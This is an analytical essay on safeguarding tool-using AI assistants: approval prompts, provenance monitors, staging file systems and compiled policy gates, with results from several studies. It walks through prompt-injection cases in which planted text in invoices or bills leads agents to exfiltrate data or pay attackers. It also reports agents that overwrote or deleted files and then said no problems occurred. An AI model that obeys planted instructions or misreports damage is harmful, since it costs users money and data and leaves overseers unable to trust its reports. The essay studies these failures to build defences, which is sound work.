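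An approval is also worthless if the assistant can run something other than what the user saw. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, recommend showing the tool, the file and the recipient that a monitor has recorded, rather than the model's description of them, and checking again if the arguments change after the review. For the airline, code could do it this way:

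1. Save the proposed call with all its arguments, and note the current state of the reservation and the price.
2. Build the question from those saved values and the database.
3. When the customer approves, mark that one saved call as approved.
4. Just before running it, compare the call and the reservation with the saved versions. If the fare has risen from $200 to $240, ask again.
5. Cancel the approval once the call has run, so that the model can't reuse it.

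OpenAI's guide gives a small example of a similar approach. The program permits a click only on one part of a parcel-collection page, and it checks the position again just before clicking because the page may have changed since the approval.

### When a question is worth asking

An assistant that asks about every step saves its user very little work. One simple rule compares the loss that a question prevents with the trouble it causes. Ask if

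q × p × L > c

where p is the chance that the action is wrong, L is the loss if it runs anyway, q is the share of wrong actions that the user catches when asked, and c is the cost of interrupting her. Eric Horvitz, whose work Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, discuss, had earlier proposed models of expected utility for deciding when software should offer a service.

Suppose, for illustration, that an action has a 1% chance of being wrong (p), an error loses $500 (L), and interrupting the user with a question costs $1 (c). If the assistant doesn't ask, the expected loss is $5. Asking saves $4 if the user catches 80% of errors, which is well worth the $1, but only 50 cents if she catches 10%, which isn't. It breaks even when she catches 20% (q). Below that, asking isn't worthwhile, but the expected loss of $5 remains, so the operator has to reduce p with a gate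 or a judge, or reduce L with a spending cap or a way to undo the action.

The quantities change from one action to the next. L is close to zero for a fully refundable fare and large for a nonrefundable one. Evidence of an attack raises p. Anthropic's *Computer use* describes classifiers that check screenshots for planted instructions. When they detect a likely case, they steer the model to ask the user before its next action. Anthropic acknowledges that this protection won't suit every application.

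Applying the rule to one question at a time can still produce too many questions, because q falls as the user gets tired of answering. Suppose an assistant could ask about ten actions with an expected loss of $5 each and forty with an expected loss of $1.50 each. At a q of 80%, each of the forty smaller questions saves $1.20 and so passes the test. If the assistant asks only about the ten larger actions, the user gains $30 after the cost of interruption. If it asks about all fifty and the user tires and catches only half the errors, she gains only $5. These figures are invented too, and a developer would have to measure how quickly q falls for real users.

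### Spacing checks over a long task

In a long task, an early error can spoil everything after it. Zhou and colleagues watched eight people supervise assistants on jobs such as booking travel and turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. When participants found a mistake, they usually read through the history from the beginning, found the faulty step, corrected it and had the assistant redo the rest. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. Checking everything was also unpopular, and one participant said "I'd rather do it myself" if that were required.

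A rough calculation shows why the best checking interval lies between checking after every step and checking only at the end. Suppose a task has 30 steps of 30 seconds each, with a 2% chance of error at every step. A check takes 20 seconds and catches any error, and the assistant then correctly redoes all the work since the last check. Checking after every step adds about 10 minutes, almost all for the checks themselves. Checking only at the end adds about 7 minutes, almost all for redoing work. Checking every six steps adds about 3½ minutes.

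Zhou and colleagues built a more careful model of the same trade-off and tested its schedule against checking only at the end, with 48 people who each tried both. The schedule cut the average completion time by 13.54%, and 39 people preferred it. The experiment doesn't show how the schedule compares with checking every step. The method also minimises time, so it suits work that the assistant can redo. If a step is a payment, the user needs to see it before it runs, even if the schedule puts the next check later.

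### Why people stop reading

Repeated approval requests produce habituation, a weaker response to something that keeps appearing without consequence. If 1 request in 100 is harmful, a user who approves everything is right 99 times out of 100. She saves time on those 99 and may never learn about her one mistake. But an attentive user would also approve most requests if most were harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness.

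Researchers studied this problem in browsers and phones long before assistants had tools. Hossain and colleagues summarise three of the studies. Felt and colleagues (2012) found that few people paid attention to or understood the permissions Android listed when they installed an app. Böhme and Köpsell (2010) found in a field experiment that people accept consent dialogs by habit when the dialogs look like familiar boilerplate. Akhawe and Felt (2013) found that the effectiveness of browser security warnings in real use depended strongly on their design, so habituation doesn't make every warning useless.

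An assistant should not use the same dialog box for trivial and serious requests. If approving a $2,000 payment looks exactly like approving a file search, a user who has approved searches all morning may approve the payment out of habit. A payment request can look different, put the amount and the payee first, and require a different action, such as typing the amount. These changes help only while they are rare, because a user who has to type an amount thirty times a day will learn to do that without thinking too.

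Some users turn confirmations off altogether. Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports of programming assistants mishandling files and found that in 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval. More warnings wouldn't have helped those users. In 31 reports, the prompts didn't show what the command would do, so even a user who read them closely couldn't have made an informed choice.

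### Permitted steps that produce a forbidden result

Even a fresh and attentive user can approve a harmful action if nothing on her screen shows what is wrong with it. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. One supplier's note contains planted instructions, and the assistant copies the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. It then asks permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor, the tool is allowed to send files and the file name looks ordinary, but sending the file would break her restriction to summary totals.

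Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, one that a reviewer can recognise only by relating the proposed action to earlier events. A local violation, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, is visible in the call itself. They designed an interface for cumulative violations, the Cumulative Consent Ledger. It quotes the user's original restriction and shows the exact call. Above the buttons, it states the combined effect, in this case that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The user can open the recorded events behind that statement, but she has to judge for herself whether the effect breaks her restriction.

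The statement comes from a monitor that tracks where each file came from. When the assistant writes a new file z′ from inputs z₁ to zₖ, the new file inherits the ancestry L of all of them:

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

`report.csv` therefore counts as derived from the raw rows even if the assistant renames it or passes it through another file. This rule is deliberately cautious. It also covers files that contain only totals, so the monitor has to also check how the assistant derived them. The monitor labels each proposed action as allowed, a violation or, if its records are incomplete, unknown.

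To test the interface, 80 volunteers each made 12 approval decisions, half of them on harmful requests, for 960 decisions in all. Each person used one of four interfaces:

| Interface | What it shows | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact call | Adds the tool's arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
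| Log | Adds the user's restriction and every earlier event, in order of time | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | The same facts as the log, organised around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Approval of harmful requests fell by 30.8 percentage points between the plain prompt and the ledger, and moving from the plain prompt to the log accounted for 22.5 of those points. The evidence for organising that information is weaker. People approved 29 of 120 harmful requests with the ledger and 39 of 120 with the log. After adjustment for the kind of task and other factors, the difference was 7.9 points in the ledger's favour, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The ledger was faster than the log, though it took about twice as long as the plain prompt. When a violation depended on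 a chain of several steps, the ledger did no better than the log, and people approved 7 of 30 such requests with each.

These results can go into the rule for when to ask. The share of harmful requests that people caught, q, was 45% with the plain prompt and 76% with the ledger. Suppose the plain prompt costs $1 of the user's time and the ledger costs $2. If 1% of actions are harmful, the ledger is worth the extra dollar when a harmful action would cause a loss above about $325. A developer could use the plain prompt for smaller actions and the ledger for larger ones. This calculation ignores harmless requests, 14% of which ledger users refused. It also probably overstates q, because half the requests participants saw were harmful on average, and somebody who sees one a month would be less alert.

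The ledger is only as reliable as its monitor, which Hossain and colleagues tested separately. Of 120 staged violations, the monitor flagged 107, missed 7 and reported incomplete evidence for 6. It also raised false alerts on 5 of 120 harmless cases. The monitor relied mostly on tracking earlier events. Without its record of accumulated state, its detection of cumulative violations fell from 86% to 20%.

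Hossain and colleagues also used the monitor to block both violations and unknowns without involving a person. For an assistant built on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, the share of attacked runs that ended in a harmful action fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, while completed harmless runs fell from 104 to 100 out of 120. A second small model gave similar results. When the monitor received only part of the record and unknowns were blocked, only 77% of harmless runs finished. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending the unknown cases to the user and stating what evidence is missing. This seems a better use of the user's attention than asking about actions the monitor can settle, provided the records are complete enough to keep unknown cases rare.

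### Acting first and undoing later

If people tire of approving actions in advance, an assistant can act first and let them reverse the result. GoEX, a research system from 2024, was an early proposal for doing this with language models. This approach reduces the loss L in the rule above, so the assistant needs to ask about fewer actions.

An assistant can draft an email and leave the user to send it, or hold the email in a queue for ten minutes so that she can withdraw it. Software can save a snapshot before each change, or keep changes in a separate copy until she accepts them. If an action has already taken effect, a compensating action can offset it, as when an airline rebooks a passenger whose flight it wrongly cancelled.

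Compensation is usually the weakest of these. Once the airline cancels a passenger's seat, it may sell it to somebody else, and she may have to rebook on a later flight. A short delay avoids this, because she keeps the seat until the cancellation takes effect. The airline should then apply the 24-hour rule from the time of her request, or the delay could make her lose the refund.

The reports that Zhong and colleagues collected show how badly assistants need a way to undo their actions. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and come mostly from public bug trackers, with others from social media, forums, blogs and a US vulnerability database. In 207 of them, somebody had suffered harm or demonstrated an attack. Overwriting made up 44% of those cases, deletion 39% and leaked secrets 17%. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the damage was permanent, 31% was easy to repair and 29%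 took substantial effort. People are more likely to report a serious loss than a trivial one, so these figures aren't rates for all mistakes, but they show that ordinary backups often weren't enough.

Users can only undo a change they know about, so an undo button alone wouldn't have solved the problem. In 68% of the cases where the assistant's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. Just after erasing a file, one assistant reported that no problems had occurred. The system that stores the files therefore has to record the changes, because the model's account may omit the damage.

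YoloFS provides such a record by sitting between the assistant and the real files. Zhong and colleagues describe what happens when an assistant builds a program that includes a malicious component:

1. The assistant runs the build command without asking. YoloFS saves every change it makes in a staging area and leaves the real files as they were.
2. The malicious component tries to read the user's SSH key. YoloFS pauses it and asks the user, who refuses.
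3. When the command ends, YoloFS takes a snapshot and gives the assistant a list of the changes and the refused access.
4. The assistant sees that something is wrong, returns to the previous snapshot and tries a different component.
5. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and commits or discards them. The assistant can't commit anything itself.

Claude Code with YoloFS was tested on 11 tasks in which a routine command had a destructive side effect, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. It noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of them. In the other 3, it treated the damage as normal. For example, one script copied the source code to another folder and then deleted the original, which Claude Code treated as part of deploying the program. The changes were still in the staging area, so a user could have rejected them.

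Nobody tested whether users would review a long list of changes. The test projects had between 10 and 41 lines of code, while a real session may leave hundreds of changes. Asking for one decision at the end also resembles what most of Zhou and colleagues' participants disliked. Snapshots limit the harm from finding a fault late, because the user can return to the last good state, but she still has to find the fault in a long list. For long tasks, it makes sense to combine the two methods by staging changes throughout and having the user review them a few times along the way.

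On 112 routine file tasks, YoloFS needed an average of 0.4 answers from the user per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code without it, and both succeeded almost every time. Codex, which works in a sandbox, also needed 0.4. Since the user answers as many questions with staging as with a sandbox, the advantage of staging is that she can recover files inside the project.

### Why payments and disclosures resist undoing

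Staging works on files because the software controls every copy that matters. A payment changes another organisation's records, and getting the money back depends on that organisation's cooperation. A shop may refund Fowler's eggs but keep the delivery fee, and a fraudster can move a transfer to another account before anyone complains. The assistant can still stage everything up to the payment by filling the basket, choosing the delivery time and leaving the order at the checkout. Asking the user at that point takes a few seconds and can prevent the whole loss.

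Disclosure is harder to undo, because a recipient who returns or deletes a file may still have read it. The owner of a leaked password can make it useless by changing it, but a patient can't do the same with a leaked diagnosis. A user can withdraw a queued email only before it is sent.

YoloFS asks before an assistant reads a protected file, even though reading changes nothing on the disk, because once the contents are in the model's input, they can turn up in a later message or tool call. The provider that runs the model may also have received them. An operator could instead allow the read and control what leaves, as the ledger's monitor tries to do, but that requires tracking the information through every file and message derived from it. If the task doesn't require the secret, refusing the read is simpler, and a fixed rule can do that without asking the user.

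## Can written policies be turned into correct rules?

A fixed rule helps only if somebody has written it correctly, and most policies are written in prose. The airline's cancellation gate implements one paragraph of policy in about ten lines of code. An engineer has to do the same for every other paragraph and tool, and repeat some of the work whenever the airline changes its fares. Yu and colleagues argue that hand-written gates only move the bottleneck from the model to this engineer.

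A language model can read the policy and draft the rules much faster than a person can, but it may misread a clause, and the gate will then apply the mistake to every customer. People make such mistakes too. Reddy and colleagues wrote their baggage gate by hand, and it should have allowed 40 of the 42 calls it blocked. The dispute is therefore about which method leaves fewer errors after checking, and how much work the checking takes.

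### How NOMOS produces a rule

Yu and colleagues built NOMOS at a company called Corners, and their paper counts the defects in rules that a model extracted. They have submitted it to the IEEE, an engineering association that publishes journals, so it hasn't yet passed peer review. Corners keeps the software private but has released the rules, the compilation reports and the separate rules that Yu and colleagues used to count violations. The software works in four steps:

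1. Parse: code splits the policy into clauses and notes which section each came from.
2. Extract: a 26-billion-parameter open model matches each clause to a condition and to the tools that the condition should guard. It does this five times, because its answers vary even at temperature zero.
3. Check: code compares each candidate rule with the descriptions of the tools and repairs or rejects those that can't work. It then drops candidates that only a minority of the five readings produced.
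4. Emit: code writes out the surviving rules, each with the sentence it came from.

From the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", the model produced a candidate rule that blocks `update_reservation_flights` when the condition `cabin_is_basic_economy` holds. People prepared 34 such conditions for the three τ²-bench domains, so the model doesn't write the code that looks up the cabin. They also prepared two tables that list which tools can satisfy each condition and which arguments each condition reads. The model may only complete the phrase "block when" with a condition from the list. When an earlier version let the model phrase rules freely, it inverted some of them and blocked the case that the policy permits. The restricted form eliminated that error.

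### Rules that could never work

The retail policy requires the assistant to authenticate each customer first, by finding her user ID from her email address or from her name and zip code. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including `find_user_id_by_email` and its counterpart for names and zip codes. Only those two tools can authenticate a customer, so the rule would have blocked every tool permanently. The check has a table that lists the two tools as the ones that satisfy the condition, so it exempted them and left the rest of the rule in place.

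Other candidates were wrong in different ways. One group required the customer's approval before calls that only look something up, such as checking a flight's status. Another applied the insurance condition to the tool that changes flights. That tool takes no insurance argument, so the rule would have blocked it permanently. Some candidates required authentication in the airline domain, which has no authentication tools. A much stronger commercial model made the same mistake, writing a rule that would have refused every call to all 14 airline tools.

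| | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates from five readings | 79 | 53 |
| Rejected because they couldn't work | 24 | 2 |
| Rejected because too few readings agreed | 3 | 1 |
| Merged as duplicates | 42 | 45 |
| Rules enforced | 10 | 5 |

Only 10 of 79 airline candidates and 5 of 53 retail candidates became rules. Most of the others repeated a rule from another reading, so these counts understate how well the model did. A better measure is the share of candidates with a structural defect, including defects that code could repair, which was 37% for the airline and 13% for retail.

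Yu and colleagues tested what the checks contribute by turning them all off for a second set of candidates. Without the checks, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules couldn't work, whereas every rule produced with the checks on could. The checks need no second model and run in milliseconds, so there is little reason to enforce extracted rules without them. However, they examine only one rule at a time. If two rules each guard the tool that satisfies the other, both pass the checks, but the assistant can use neither tool.

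### Rules that work but misstate the policy

A rule can pass every structural check and still misstate the policy. The telecom policy includes the instruction "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request". NOMOS turned this into a rule that forbids sending a payment request while a bill is overdue, which is the only time the assistant should send one.

Yu and colleagues caught this by replaying the rules over recorded conversations in which an assistant without a gate had succeeded. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests. It applied the same condition to the tool that resumes a phone line, but would have refused none of the 44 calls to that tool, so they could keep that half of the rule. The replay flags a rule only if the rule refuses at least 90% of a tool's calls, and no airline or retail rule reached that level.

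The basic economy rule has an error that the replay missed. The policy lets basic economy passengers move to a higher cabin if they keep the same flights, but the same airline tool handles both cabin and flight changes, and the rule blocks both. An audit of refusals found four upgrades that the gate should have allowed. An earlier comparison with hand-written reference rules had found nothing wrong because those rules contained the same mistake about basic economy and also refused all 228 airline calls that the compiled rules refused.

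Missing rules are even harder to notice, because they never block anything. The model drew candidate rules from only 6 of the airline policy's 8 sections and 8 of the retail policy's 12. With the gate on, 40 retail changes still broke the policy, and 21 of those involved two clauses that NOMOS had no rule for: where a refund may go, and whether a customer may exchange an item for the same item. *AgentSpec*, an earlier system that Yu and colleagues cite, had a similar weakness. The rules a model wrote for it had 96% precision and 71% recall, meaning that few were wrong but many cases weren't covered.

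Even with these gaps, the compiled rules sharply reduced violations, as described earlier. The airline assistant succeeded in 47.6% of runs with the 10 compiled rules, 42.8% with the 16 hand-written ones, and 46.4% with rules that the commercial model extracted for $1.02. Fifty tasks are too few to show that the methods are equally good, but the cheap compilation was not clearly worse.

A person could also read all ten rules in an afternoon, with each printed beside the policy sentence it came from. A reader who knew the fare rules might well have noticed the problem with cabin upgrades. To find the omissions, the reader would need to go through the policy sentence by sentence and look for the rule that covers each one.

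### How many times must the customer say yes?

Some apparent translation errors occur because the policy has more than one reasonable meaning. The airline's policy requires the assistant to list the details of an action and get an explicit "yes" before it changes the database. Suppose the assistant offers to cancel a customer's Friday flight and book her on Sunday's, and she says yes. On a strict reading, her answer covers only the cancellation, and the booking needs another yes. On a permissive reading, it covers everything the assistant just listed.

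The choice considerably changes the share of state-changing calls that count as violations:

| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One yes per change | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| One yes for the listed batch | 36.8% | 2.6% | 13.6% | 5.3% |

The gate helps on either reading, but more than 40% of the airline assistant's apparent violations disappear on the permissive one. In retail, whether the gate improves the overall result also depends on the reading. Yu and colleagues measured the share of runs that succeeded without breaking any encoded rule. With the gate, this share rose from 41.0% to 47.8% on the strict reading, but only from 47.1% to 47.8% on the permissive one, and the second increase could easily be chance.

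NOMOS enforces the strict reading: its gate accepts each approval for only one attempt, even if that attempt fails. In one airline conversation, the customer approved a booking, but the first attempt failed because of a formatting error. The gate refused the assistant's second attempt at the same booking, and the assistant transferred her to a member of staff. This rule protects against an assistant departing from what the customer approved, but comparing the retry's arguments with the saved ones would also do that, without blocking an identical retry.

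Yu and colleagues asked a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to judge 160 of the calls, and it agreed with their checking rules on about half of them, no better than chance. They attributed 43 of the 77 disagreements over the encoded clauses to different readings of the confirmation clause, either on how many changes one yes covers or on whether the assistant had to list the details first. In another 30, the judge made a factual error, such as treating a booking made 23 hours earlier as too old for the 24-hour rule. The checking rules were wrong in 3, and one disagreement remained unresolved.

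The sentence is ambiguous, so a compiler can't determine which reading the airline intended. The airline has to decide, preferably before anyone writes the rule. If it wants customers to approve whole plans, so that nobody gives up a Friday seat before securing one on Sunday, it should choose the permissive reading and state it in the policy.

### Paying only recipients the user knows

The most useful rule in the NOMOS tests is the banking rule that allows payments only to recipients whom the user has named or who appear in the account's transaction history. It concerns provenance, meaning where a value came from. AgentDojo's banking tasks have no written policy, so Yu and colleagues wrote a one-page policy themselves.

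Suppose the assistant opens a bill and finds planted text telling it to send money to a stranger's account. The gate checks for the account number in the user's messages and the transaction history, and refuses the payment because the number is in neither. This check doesn't depend on recognising the text as an attack. Seven of the benchmark's nine attacks depend on paying a new recipient, so this rule covers them however the attacker words the message. Two other rules cover the rest. In 183 of 432 attacked runs, the assistant tried to make the attacker's call, and the gate blocked it every time.

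The rule doesn't check whether the user asked for a payment. In 8 of 288 runs under the standard attack, the assistant responded to planted instructions by sending money to someone already in the history, and the gate allowed the payment. With Llama-3.3-70B, this happened in 11 of 140 runs and cost the simulated users $41,250. Yu and colleagues also warn that an attacker might get into the history by sending the user a small payment first. The benchmark can't test this, but a stricter rule that counts only people the user has paid would prevent it.

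The rule cannot distinguish the account number on the legitimate bill that the gate refused from one in an attacker's planted sentence, because both appear only in a file. A real bank could show the user the number and ask for confirmation, but AgentDojo's users give one instruction and never reply. The first version of the banking policy required a separate confirmation, but Yu and colleagues removed that requirement after it made ordinary tasks fail. They had therefore adjusted the policy to these tasks before measuring how many it blocked.

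How much the rule interferes with ordinary tasks depends on whether users name the people and places involved. For three further sets of tasks, Yu and colleagues used a broader rule that covers any channel, address, file or venue the user hasn't named. With no attack under way, the gate lowered the share of completed travel tasks from 75% to 70%, office tasks from 87.5% to 65%, and tasks on the messaging service Slack from 90.5% to 14.3%. Slack users ask for things like a summary of the article Bob posted, so the assistant has to read messages to find the link. A provenance rule should interfere little at an airline, where customers mostly act on their own bookings, but it is close to unusable for an assistant that follows up on other people's messages.

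*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* shows a similar tradeoff with a more permissive provenance policy, which also considers whether the user asked for the action's effect. The policy reduced the rate of successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but it also reduced the completion rate for ordinary tasks from 83.7% to 62.5%.

### Rules written for one task at a time

The refused bill suggests having a model write new rules for each request instead. *Progent*, a preprint by Shi, He and colleagues (2025), describes how to do this without letting planted text loosen the rules. Suppose a user asks the assistant to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the rules allow only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails to the user's Slack, so the model proposes to allow the tools for that too.

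A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares each proposed set of rules P′ with the current set P. If P already allows every call that P′ allows (P′ ⊆ P), the change is a narrowing and takes effect at once. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval from a person or from a setting that the developer chose. For example, once the assistant has the user's Slack name, the model can limit posts to that name without approval. If planted text then leads the model to propose allowing emails to a stranger, the solver flags the change as an expansion, and the person or setting can reject it. On AgentDojo, only 6% of changes needed approval.

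This guarantees that permissions never grow without approval, but the first set of rules may still be wrong, and setting the approver to accept everything removes the protection. In Shi and colleagues' own tests, the attack success rate on AgentDojo fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, with little loss of legitimate work.

Yu and colleagues ran Progent's public code against their own gate on the banking tasks, with the same small open model as assistant and as writer of Progent's rules:

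| | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 46.5% | 79.2% | 64.9% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 62.5% | 52.1% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 70.8% | 67.4% |

Twelve of the 16 attacks that got past Progent occurred in two tasks in which the user asked the assistant to pay a bill without naming the payee. Rules derived from such a request can't specify the recipient, so they allowed the attacker's account number. NOMOS had a rule about recipients regardless of the request. For the bill in a file, however, it blocked the attacker by refusing to pay anyone.

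The test has only 16 different tasks. NOMOS's lead of 8.3 percentage points on ordinary tasks has a 95% interval from 4.2 points in Progent's favour to 25 in NOMOS's, so the test doesn't show that NOMOS preserves more legitimate work. Yu and colleagues also knew what the attacks were when they wrote the banking policy, while Progent had only the user's request.

Another group's results suggest that how well Progent works depends heavily on the model and the tasks. In *ActGov*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested it on AgentDojo with DeepSeek-v4-pro, a stronger model. With Progent, the assistant completed 81.6% of ordinary tasks, compared with 87.8% without defences, and under 1% of attacks succeeded. On AgentDyn, a benchmark that requires the assistant to follow legitimate instructions from third parties, it completed only 21.7% with Progent, against 76.7% without defences. They too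 were comparing Progent with their own system.

### Tests, proofs and logic programs

Other researchers let a model draft the rules and focus on checking the draft, most simply with tests. In ToolGuard, by Zwerdling and colleagues (2025), a model writes examples of tool calls that follow or break the policy, software turns them into tests, and the model rewrites each tool's guard code until it passes. Yu and colleagues point out that this certifies the code only for the cases the generated tests cover. If the model has misread the policy, its examples may repeat the mistake. The ToolGuard paper appeared in the industry track of EMNLP 2025, a peer-reviewed conference, but in a later comparison by Kang and colleagues, the guards lowered the scores of two of three assistants.

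Tests cover only the cases somebody has thought of, whereas a proof covers every possible input. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, a preprint from Google, begin by having a model look for ambiguities in the request and put questions to the user. If no user is available, the software picks the most plausible reading itself. A model then writes the policy as a function p, together with a contract: conditions C_pre that hold before the function runs and conditions C_post that must hold after it. After some generated tests, a program called Nagini tries to prove

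{C_pre} p {C_post}

which means that whenever the first conditions hold, running p makes the second ones true. If the proof fails, the error goes back to the model for another attempt.

For the airline, the contract might say that the function must refuse to cancel an uninsured economy ticket more than 24 hours old unless the airline has cancelled a flight. A proof would show that no combination of inputs can make the function break this rule. But if the model wrote 48 hours in both the function and the contract, the proof would still succeed. A model also supplies the function's inputs while the assistant is working, and if it took the booking time from a customer's false claim, the proven function would approve the cancellation. Neither Yu and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues could include VeriGuard in their tests, because its code isn't public.

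FORGE, the system in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, uses Datalog, a logic language in which a conclusion follows when every listed condition holds. This rule blocks an action `a` if it sends something outside the organisation, untrusted material influenced it, and it carries a secret:

```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

Other rules pass the labels along, so an email that depends on a summary of an untrusted document is tainted too. A Datalog program always reaches a definite answer, and software can check it for contradictions and redundant rules. FORGE guarantees that actions the rules deny never run, provided every action goes through its monitor and the recorded facts are accurate.

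That guarantee applies only after the policy has been translated into Datalog. The preprint warns that a model's translation from prose "carries no formal guarantee". It recommends checking that every requirement has a rule and that every rule comes from a requirement. The first check is meant to catch the kind of omission that NOMOS left in the retail rules. An early version raised success from 58% to 98% on six selected τ²-bench tasks. On the full benchmark, with three strong models, success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for retail. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did slightly worse with the airline rules (81.0%) than without them (82.5%).

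ActGov limits the model's part while the assistant is working. Zhang and colleagues, at the Southern University of Science and Technology in China, let a model answer only narrow questions with fixed options, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source. Code adds the facts it can establish itself, and fixed rules decide. A model drafts those rules beforehand and administrators review them. In between, a solver looks for

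∃ r, v : Domain(r) ∧ P(r, v) ∧ ¬A(r, v)

that is, for some permitted combination of facts r that leads the rules P to a decision v violating a safety requirement A. If it finds one, the rules go back for revision. If none exists, no combination of recorded facts can lead to a decision that breaks the stated requirements. The model can still record a wrong fact, and a requirement that nobody stated goes unchecked.

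The ActGov results, also in a preprint, show that how well such rules work can depend heavily on the tasks used to develop them. Zhang and colleagues refined the rules on half of each benchmark's attack cases and tested them on the other half. With rules developed on AgentDyn, an assistant using DeepSeek-v4-pro completed 60% of that benchmark's ordinary tasks and let through 0.7% of attacks. With rules developed on AgentDojo, it completed only 10% of those tasks and let through no attacks, mainly because the rules blocked nearly everything. An operator who adds tools will therefore probably need to revise the rules.

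Proofs and solvers remove a class of mistakes that are hard to spot by reading, so they are worth having where a wrong action would do serious damage. They don't settle what a sentence means or whether every sentence has a rule, which were the questions that caused the most trouble in NOMOS. For an airline with ten or twenty rules, the structural checks, a replay over past conversations and a careful reader are probably a better place to start than a theorem prover.

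### Evidence that would settle the dispute

None of these systems has been tested in published work on a policy that a company enforces. The τ²-bench policies are benchmark documents, and Yu and colleagues wrote the AgentDojo policies themselves. A real airline's policy is likely to be longer, with exceptions in staff memos and clauses that contradict each other. Compilers and engineers that can turn a tidy document into ten good rules may do much worse on a policy like that.

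Researchers would also need reference rules written by people who did not help build the compiler. These people should include the policy's owner, since an outside engineer can misread the policy as easily as a model can, and both misread the part about cabin upgrades. Two of them could encode the same policy separately and then compare results. Where they disagree, the policy is ambiguous, and it would be unfair to count the compiler's choice as an error.

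The work of maintaining rules over time is the least studied part, although reducing it is the main argument for automation. Yu and colleagues describe the work behind the hand-written rules only as "engineer time", and they don't report the hours spent preparing the 34 conditions and their tables either. A useful experiment would follow one operator through a year of fare changes and new tools. One team would edit the rules by hand, and another would recompile and review them. Researchers would record the hours each team spent, the legitimate requests each set of rules refused and the violations each set let through.

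## Do people or models catch more harmful actions?

When no fixed rule can determine whether an action is acceptable, the operator has to leave the decision to the user or a model. Most of the direct evidence on which of them misses fewer harmful actions comes from programming assistants. Anthropic published the largest comparison in August 2026 to justify making auto mode, its model judge, the default in Claude Code. The results favour the model by a wide margin, but Anthropic sells the model, and some of the results are much weaker than others.

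### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the command did no damage because only the prompt's text had changed.

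The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the tester approved, while testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. The other two numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

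Requiring approval from both a tester and auto mode would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6%), about half a percentage point more than auto mode alone. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, while their average refusal rate would have given about 16. People and models may overlook some of the same things, which makes a tired user a poor backup for a model.

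Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The testers' decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue explains only a small part of the gap between testers and auto mode. Even if testers had stayed as alert as they were at the start, they would still have approved about five in six dangerous commands.

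The setting probably explains more. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, and they might reasonably have assumed that the test environment was disposable. But knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful than usual.

The test was also fairly easy for auto mode. Most of the early misses that Anthropic examined happened because auto mode treated something the user had said as broader permission than it was, but a command inserted by researchers is unlikely to resemble anything the user asked for. The study also didn't count false alarms in a comparable way, and a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The closest figure comes from Anthropic's own employees' work, where the first version of auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless calls.

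These objections could explain much of the gap, but to close it they would have to explain all 75 percentage points. The study is good evidence that the model catches more blatantly harmful commands than users do when they approve commands one after another in a long session.

### What approval rates can show

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to the same post. Anthropic's earlier report on auto mode gave a figure of 93%. The company takes the higher figure as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex. That may well be true, but the approval rate isn't enough to show it.

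Let h be the share of requests that are harmful, m the share of harmful requests that the user approves, and f the share of harmless requests that she refuses for some other reason. Her approval rate is

(1 − h)(1 − f) + h × m

Suppose h is 1% and f is 2%. A user who catches every harmful request approves 97.0% of all requests. A user who catches only 13.6% of them, as the testers did, approves 97.9%. The approval rates are close because harmful requests are so rare. Somebody has to know which requests were harmful to tell the two users apart.

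Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that users scrutinize plans more closely, and a plan in plain English is easier to judge than a shell command. But users can also reject a harmless plan because they prefer another approach, so the higher rate doesn't show that they catch more harmful actions when reviewing plans.

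A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts disabled, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Without a model judge, users who switch the prompts off would realistically have no check on the assistant's actions.

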